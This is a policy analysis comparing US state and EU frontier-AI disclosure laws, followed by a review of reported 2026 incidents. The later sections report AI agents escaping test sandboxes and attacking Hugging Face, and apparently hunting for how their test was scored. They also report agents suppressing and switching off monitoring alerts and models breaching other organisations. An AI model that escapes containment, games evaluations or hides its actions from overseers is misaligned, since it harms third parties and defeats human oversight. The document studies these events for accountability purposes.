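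The low scores for weight security are much weaker evidence. By the 2025 transparency index, eight of the 13 companies had disclosed something about how they prevent theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to disclosures that their index prompted. Some companies had apparently taken precautions that they did not describe until someone asked. But describing precautions does not show that they work. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade spending on weight security, because companies disclose so little about it, and the institute generally had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

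High scores need the same caution. A company can publish a detailed framework and then ignore it, or test a model thoroughly only after its own staff have begun to use it. OpenAI told the institute that it completed some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. Outsiders learned this because OpenAI answered a survey question, which a company that had behaved worse could have left blank. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics asked whether it had followed its framework for that model. To answer such a question, someone outside the company needs to see the test results and the reasons for the release.

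## What does the law now require developers to disclose?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer their most advanced models nationwide, including in those states.

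### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold long after its first training run.

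Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. All of this can go in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards may have to change little.

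The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of people to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably fall outside this definition, so its developer could leave that danger out of its report and still comply.

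A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the law only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

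Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including the regular summaries of internal-use risks described earlier. All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

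The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer initially judges whether the risk was materially higher.

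California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies are large enough for the full duties to apply, so the office may have to remove much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule applies beyond the documents the law requires, so a false claim in a blog post or an interview could also break it.

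### The "trust but verify" argument

California's approach came out of the failure of SB 1047. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, according to CSIS. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers need to make better rules later. It relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank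 AEI, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 does more to support trust in developers' disclosures than to help anyone verify them. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model or demand the results behind a company's summary. The attorney general can sue, but first needs some reason to think a company has broken the law. That reason may have to come from an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation for reporting certain dangers and violations.

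CSIS reports that legislators added a stronger check, mandatory outside evaluation, to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step but write that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their group has ties to both the state and the developers. Since contributing to the study, one member has gone to work for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic and a third for OpenAI.

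### When a company's own rules become enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer still writes its own framework, but breaking it is now a civil violation. If it skips a test it promised to run, the attorney general can sue, whereas before 2026 the developer risked mainly criticism.

Suppose company A promises in its framework to have outsiders spend four weeks attacking the classifier that blocks dangerous questions about viruses, and to release the model only if the classifier stops 99 per cent of the attacks. Company B promises only "appropriate safeguards". Both release a model after two weeks of attacks, with a classifier that stops 95 per cent. Company A has broken the law and company B probably hasn't, even though their models are equally dangerous.

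Company A's lawyers will therefore want the company to promise less in its next framework. The law allows this. It also gives the company 30 days to publish a change after making it, so outsiders could rely for most of a month on a rule the company has already dropped.

If a company weakens its framework, though, it has to do so publicly, and it can't lawfully claim to follow a rule that it ignores. The mechanism is therefore better at exposing broken promises than at making companies promise more. SB 53 itself gives a company a reason to keep its rules loose, although customers or competitors might push it towards stricter ones.

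### What New York adds

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53. The rewrite also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) now has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definition of a critical safety incident, and it requires nearly the same transparency report. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

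The differences mostly make New York's law stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which might give the state a stronger case against company B's two-word promise. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so they can't wait for a long internal investigation to finish.

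A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information materially changes. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5 per cent of it in the past five years. The state can use these details to contact the company and identify who has a financial interest in it, but they don't show what a model can do.

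The most important difference may be who administers the law. The New York State Legislature gave the job to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, and authorised it to make rules, so New York can extend its reporting requirements without another statute. The office may, for example, consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send it their frameworks. SB 53 expressly lets California's emergency office make rules only to recognise federal reporting standards as equivalent.

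### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law repeats most of SB 53 and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and its disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare companies.

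From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the law's requirements, and assess the developer's internal controls.

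The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. An auditor would have to report that company A missed its target, but company B could pass by following a weak framework.

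### Wider duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also has two levels of duties. The first level applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The company must write technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Some open-source models are exempt from the duties to write documentation and inform those businesses.

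The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. CSIS notes that the European rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and that they apply to more models than any American state law.

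In Europe, the statute itself requires developers to reduce risk, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could still break the law. Company B would have to persuade the Commission that its safeguards were adequate, while in California it would mainly have to show that it had kept its own vague promise.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

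Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European system gives the regulator more information than the American laws do, but it may give the public less information about severe risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A developer that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August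 2025.

### The four laws side by side

The table shows the duties of a developer that meets every threshold.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models that the Commission designates |
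| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What they publish | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model report if needed |
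| What they file in confidence | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
| What counts as an incident | Weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills someone; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
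| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | No yearly compliance audit; the code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
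| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the emergency agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |

### One model in four markets

Suppose a developer has revenue of $600 million in 2026. On 1 March 2027, it releases a model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and used it internally for some months before the release.

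| When | What the developer owes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission | EU |
| From 1 January 2027 | A disclosure statement and a share of the state's administrative costs | New York, Illinois |
| From 1 January 2027 | A published framework that it must follow | California, New York |
| By 1 March 2027 | A transparency report with risk summaries | California, New York, Illinois |
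| By 1 March 2027 | A public summary of training content, a copyright policy, documents for business customers, and a framework and model report for the AI Office | EU |
| Normally every three months | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois |
| Within 30 days of a material change to its framework | The new text and a justification | California, New York; Illinois from 2028 |
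| From 1 January 2028 | A published framework under Illinois law and a yearly audit | Illinois |

The entries for the EU assume that the developer has signed the code. Illinois's act gives no separate start date for the transparency report, so the report appears to be due from 2027, even though the state won't require the framework behind it until 2028. The developer will already have a framework because California and New York require one.

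One good system card could serve as the transparency report in all three states, as long as its risk summaries are machine-readable for Illinois. The extra work in the United States is therefore smaller than you might expect from the number of rows. The European model report needs much more detail, but the company can use the same tests for it.

Suppose thieves copy the model's weights and use them in an attack that injures several people. The developer learns of both the theft and the injuries at noon on 1 June. If lives are still in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority by noon on 2 June. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 4 June. The European code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which makes that report due by 6 June. California's report is due by 16 June.

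If nobody had been hurt, the theft would not have required a report under any of the three state laws, but the European deadline would have been the same.

### A smaller model or a smaller company

If the developer had trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and had no larger one, none of the three state laws would apply, whatever its revenue. It would not have to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report under them. Other state laws would still apply, such as AB 2013, California's law on training data. In the EU, all the duties in the example would remain, because the model's training compute would be four times the threshold.

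This difference affects about fifteen models that Epoch AI placed between the two thresholds. Some of these models may be more dangerous than an older model that used more compute. Because thresholds can become outdated, the California Legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

The developer could also cross the American threshold later, if another 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning brought the model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company would then be a large frontier developer, and the three states would require a transparency report from it by the time it released the new version.

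Lower revenue would also greatly reduce the company's duties. Suppose the model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations but the company earned only $400 million in 2026. The company would have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It wouldn't need a framework, a published risk assessment or an audit. In all three states, the civil penalties described above apply only to large developers, so the company wouldn't face a fine under these statutes even for breaching the duties it does have.

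The revenue threshold protects small businesses, but revenue doesn't measure what a company can build. At the prices in the earlier cost example, a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million. A well-funded start-up could pay for that before it had any revenue.

### How much could a violation cost?

Compare the developer that earns $600 million a year with one that earns $60 billion.

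| Maximum penalty | $600 million in revenue | $60 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.17 per cent, or about 15 hours of revenue | 0.0017 per cent, or about 9 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, $3 million for a later violation | 0.5 per cent, or about 44 hours | 0.005 per cent, or about 26 minutes |
| EU, 3 per cent of turnover | $18 million, or about 11 days | $1.8 billion, or about 11 days |

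At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, €15 million is about $17 million, so the 3 per cent figure is slightly higher even for the smaller company. For a developer with $100 million in revenue, the fixed amount would apply and could take about 17 per cent of that revenue.

Penalties under the three state laws can add up, so a developer that failed to report one incident could owe up to $3 million in total, or $7 million if it had broken the New York and Illinois laws before. The statutes don't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a missing report as one violation or several. It would have to find about 600 violations at $3 million each to match the larger company's maximum European fine.

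An EU fine could come close to the $2 billion that would have deterred haste in the earlier example of two developers in a race. State fines will probably influence a company of the larger size mainly through the bad publicity of a lawsuit. The EU can also withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the developer more than any of these fines.

People harmed by a model can't sue under the three state acts for a developer's failure to publish or report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's act, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations.

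### What general law adds

Older laws also require some disclosure from AI companies, as CNA explained in September 2026. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure must describe what happened and the likely effect on the company's finances. A developer takes on this duty when it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic set out to do in October 2026.

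But investors and the public may care about different things. A theft that halved a company's sales would clearly be material. A test that found a model slightly more useful to terrorists might have little effect on the share price, particularly if the company fixed the problem before release.

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would probably have to tell its patients. The notice would describe the stolen data rather than why the developer's controls had failed, so it might reveal very little about the agent.

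The Federal Trade Commission enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertised its safeguards as reliable while hiding known weaknesses could break this law, even if it was too small to face California's penalties. The FTC's power works best against false claims and is less certain to help against a company that made no claims about safety.

No federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by a model as soon as they discover it, although members of Congress have proposed one. The federal government tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CSIS. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts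 it, so a weak federal statute could leave the public with less information than it has now.

A company may still keep a lot to itself about a model it never releases. Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert help with a dangerous virus, and decides to use the model only for its own research. California doesn't require a transparency report, because the company hasn't released the model to anyone outside, and the finding isn't a critical safety incident, as in the earlier virus example. The state may receive only a few sentences in a confidential summary. If the company hasn't assessed the risk of internal use, the state may learn of the danger only if an employee reports it.

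## Did the promises and laws work in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The public learned about this and other escapes from a victim, journalists, outside researchers and the developers. The highest count of incidents came from a state investigation that led to a lawsuit under older laws.

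### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would check whether its models could help with cyberattacks, and it was running such a test when the agents escaped. It had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full hacking ability, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment with almost no connection to the outside world, but they got out, reached the internet through OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face.

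Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. They obtained some of the company's internal credentials and opened five customer datasets, which apparently concerned tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to OpenAI's test, though METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

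Hugging Face detected the intrusion on about 13 or 14 July, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*. It told law enforcement and, on 16 July, the public. It said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it could not identify the model. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It announced this the next day.

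State attorneys general pointed out in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, that OpenAI had not known of the escape until Hugging Face found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI has given much the same account. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

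On 29 July, Reuters reported that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It said that several models had taken part, mainly an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards, and promised better-isolated tests and closer monitoring.

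### How long did disclosure take?

Perhaps few of the incidents of 2026 qualified as critical safety incidents under SB 53, but the law's deadline for reporting such incidents, 15 days after discovery, is still a useful comparison.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

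Another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI had publicly described the escape by 25 September, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Time from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 3 days after the attack ended; 8 days for OpenAI's role |
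| OpenAI's models access Australian government websites (alleged) | June | After the Hugging Face attack | After the Hugging Face attack | At least two weeks |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent escapes during training | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September, from OpenAI | At most 5 days |

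According to NPR, Meta has also said that its AI systems broke into places they should not have. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes Google among the companies with recent incidents.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI discovered its part 11 days after the first recorded action, a delay that a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced.

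Anthropic announced its break-ins at least 91 days after the earliest one. The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have met it if it found the break-ins in the second half of July. If the deadline had started with the event, Anthropic would have been at least 76 days late.

A deadline that runs from discovery gives a careless developer more time than a careful one. Suppose agents escape from two companies on 1 June. Company A notices the same day and has to report by 16 June. Company B doesn't read its logs until 1 September and has until 16 September. Both obey the law if they report by those dates, but B's victims wait three months longer for a warning. New York's 72-hour deadline has the same weakness. To fix it, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report on them.

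Detecting an escape does not always stop it. On 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes that the agent was using an outside chatbot. But according to California's complaint, the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and at least three of them do not cover the attack.

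The clause on model weights applies only in cases of death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials and data from Hugging Face, and there were no reports of injuries.

The clause on loss of control fits the event in the ordinary sense of the words, since OpenAI lost control of its agents for days. But it too requires death or bodily injury. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would have to report it under this clause only if someone died or was injured as a result.

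The agents' conduct fits the kind of event described in the law's clause on catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. However, the harm was far below the law's minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

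The clause on deception comes closest, because it requires no harm at all, although it exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

OpenAI could argue that its agents exploited a technical flaw rather than deceiving anyone, and that it was testing the models' ability to hack. The state could reply that the test was meant to have them hack targets inside the sandbox, not escape from it. The remaining question is whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which suggests that it did, but the law does not define "materially", and the developer is the first to judge.

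A later discovery fits this clause better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents hid their actions from OpenAI this way during ordinary work, the company would mainly have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

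A narrow definition might help the office that receives reports notice serious cases, because it excludes trivial ones, such as an agent opening a website it should have left alone. But under this definition, even a multi-day attack on another company need not be reported to the state. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so the same attack in February 2027 would probably not require a report in any of the three states.

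Even a qualifying incident would produce little information. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a report has to give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public would see only an anonymised yearly summary. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho's newspaper that Governor Newsom had made a mistake when he vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed a narrower law.

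### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's report on the filing.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office claims, among other things, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped.

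The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state wants to win by showing that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way. OpenAI could answer that a developer can only find out whether a model has a dangerous skill by testing for it. The state objects to the conditions of the test, so the outcome may depend largely on what a safer test would have cost and whether it would have been as informative.

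The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly reported about two-thirds of the incidents. NPR reports that the total is also higher than the number outside researchers had found.

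The figure of 80 counts losses of control, not victims of successful attacks by OpenAI's agents. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. But in a framework for disclosing incidents, published on 16 September, the company had promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. That promise seems to cover minor incidents too, so OpenAI needs a better explanation for not publishing the rest than that they were unimportant.

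The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

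The incidents at Anthropic and Meta give that complaint some support, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Why did California use older laws?

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, although that law also forbids false statements and lets the attorney general sue. The law's narrow scope may explain this. If the attack was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

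SB 53's ban on false statements is also narrow. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company implements or complies with its safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Suppose OpenAI said that its sandboxes were secure when it had reason to doubt it. Under SB 53, the state might have to connect that statement to a catastrophic risk or to a promise in the framework, while under the Unfair Competition Law it can argue more simply that the statement was likely to mislead people. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, but SB 53 makes only the published framework enforceable.

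The older laws offer stronger remedies as well. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, whereas California is now asking the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from unlawful practices. The fines in the lawsuit could be smaller than SB 53's. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations, the total would be:

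80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, the penalty for a million customers would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The total therefore depends much more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation.

Computer crime law would have been a poor fit because, as Mondaq points out, the main federal statute against hacking requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face.

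The lawsuit shows that states can act without an AI-specific law, but suing is a slow way to get information. California sued 126 days after the attack ended, and the court may take years to decide what happened. OpenAI can also dispute whether these general laws required any particular precaution, because a judge must decide what was unfair or a nuisance without a written standard for testing AI models.

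### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 made the company's published safety framework enforceable. Critics say the release violated the framework.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the case made by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as "High" for cybersecurity. The group reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards for the High level, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet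 the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under its interpretation, a model could therefore have this skill without triggering the safeguards that depend on it. A more cautious rule would require the safeguards until the company shows that the model lacks the skill.

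As Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. Afterwards, the attorney general could have taken the dispute to court under SB 53. OpenAI could then have argued that its reading of its own document was reasonable, and the court would have had to decide what the document meant.

A numerical limit makes a promise easier to check, but a company can still dispute when the limit applies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Outsiders could at least see that the score was above the limit, which they could not have done with a rule requiring "adequate honesty".

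Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Its framework requires new safety tests if an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the earlier model still applied, and then that it had done additional tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the public had already been using this new model for seven days without a report on it. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

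Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic can keep its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy and expose only the weaker document to enforcement under SB 53.

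Anthropic could reasonably say that it would promise less overall if every promise carried a legal penalty. But its approach also limits what SB 53 can enforce, and other companies can copy it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that strict rules had a similar effect inside the company, creating "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. A binding framework could increase that pressure, since a dangerous test result would then bring legal duties as well as commercial delay.

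### The federal inquiry

On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

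An inquiry does not show that any of the companies broke the law, but this one could answer one of OpenAI's objections to California's lawsuit because it covers the whole industry. If the agency obtained comparable records from several developers, it could find out whether OpenAI lost control of its agents more often than others did or only counted such incidents more carefully. The public would benefit only if the agency published its findings or brought a case. The public first learned of the inquiry itself from a newspaper, the New York Post.

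### What came out by choice, and what did not?

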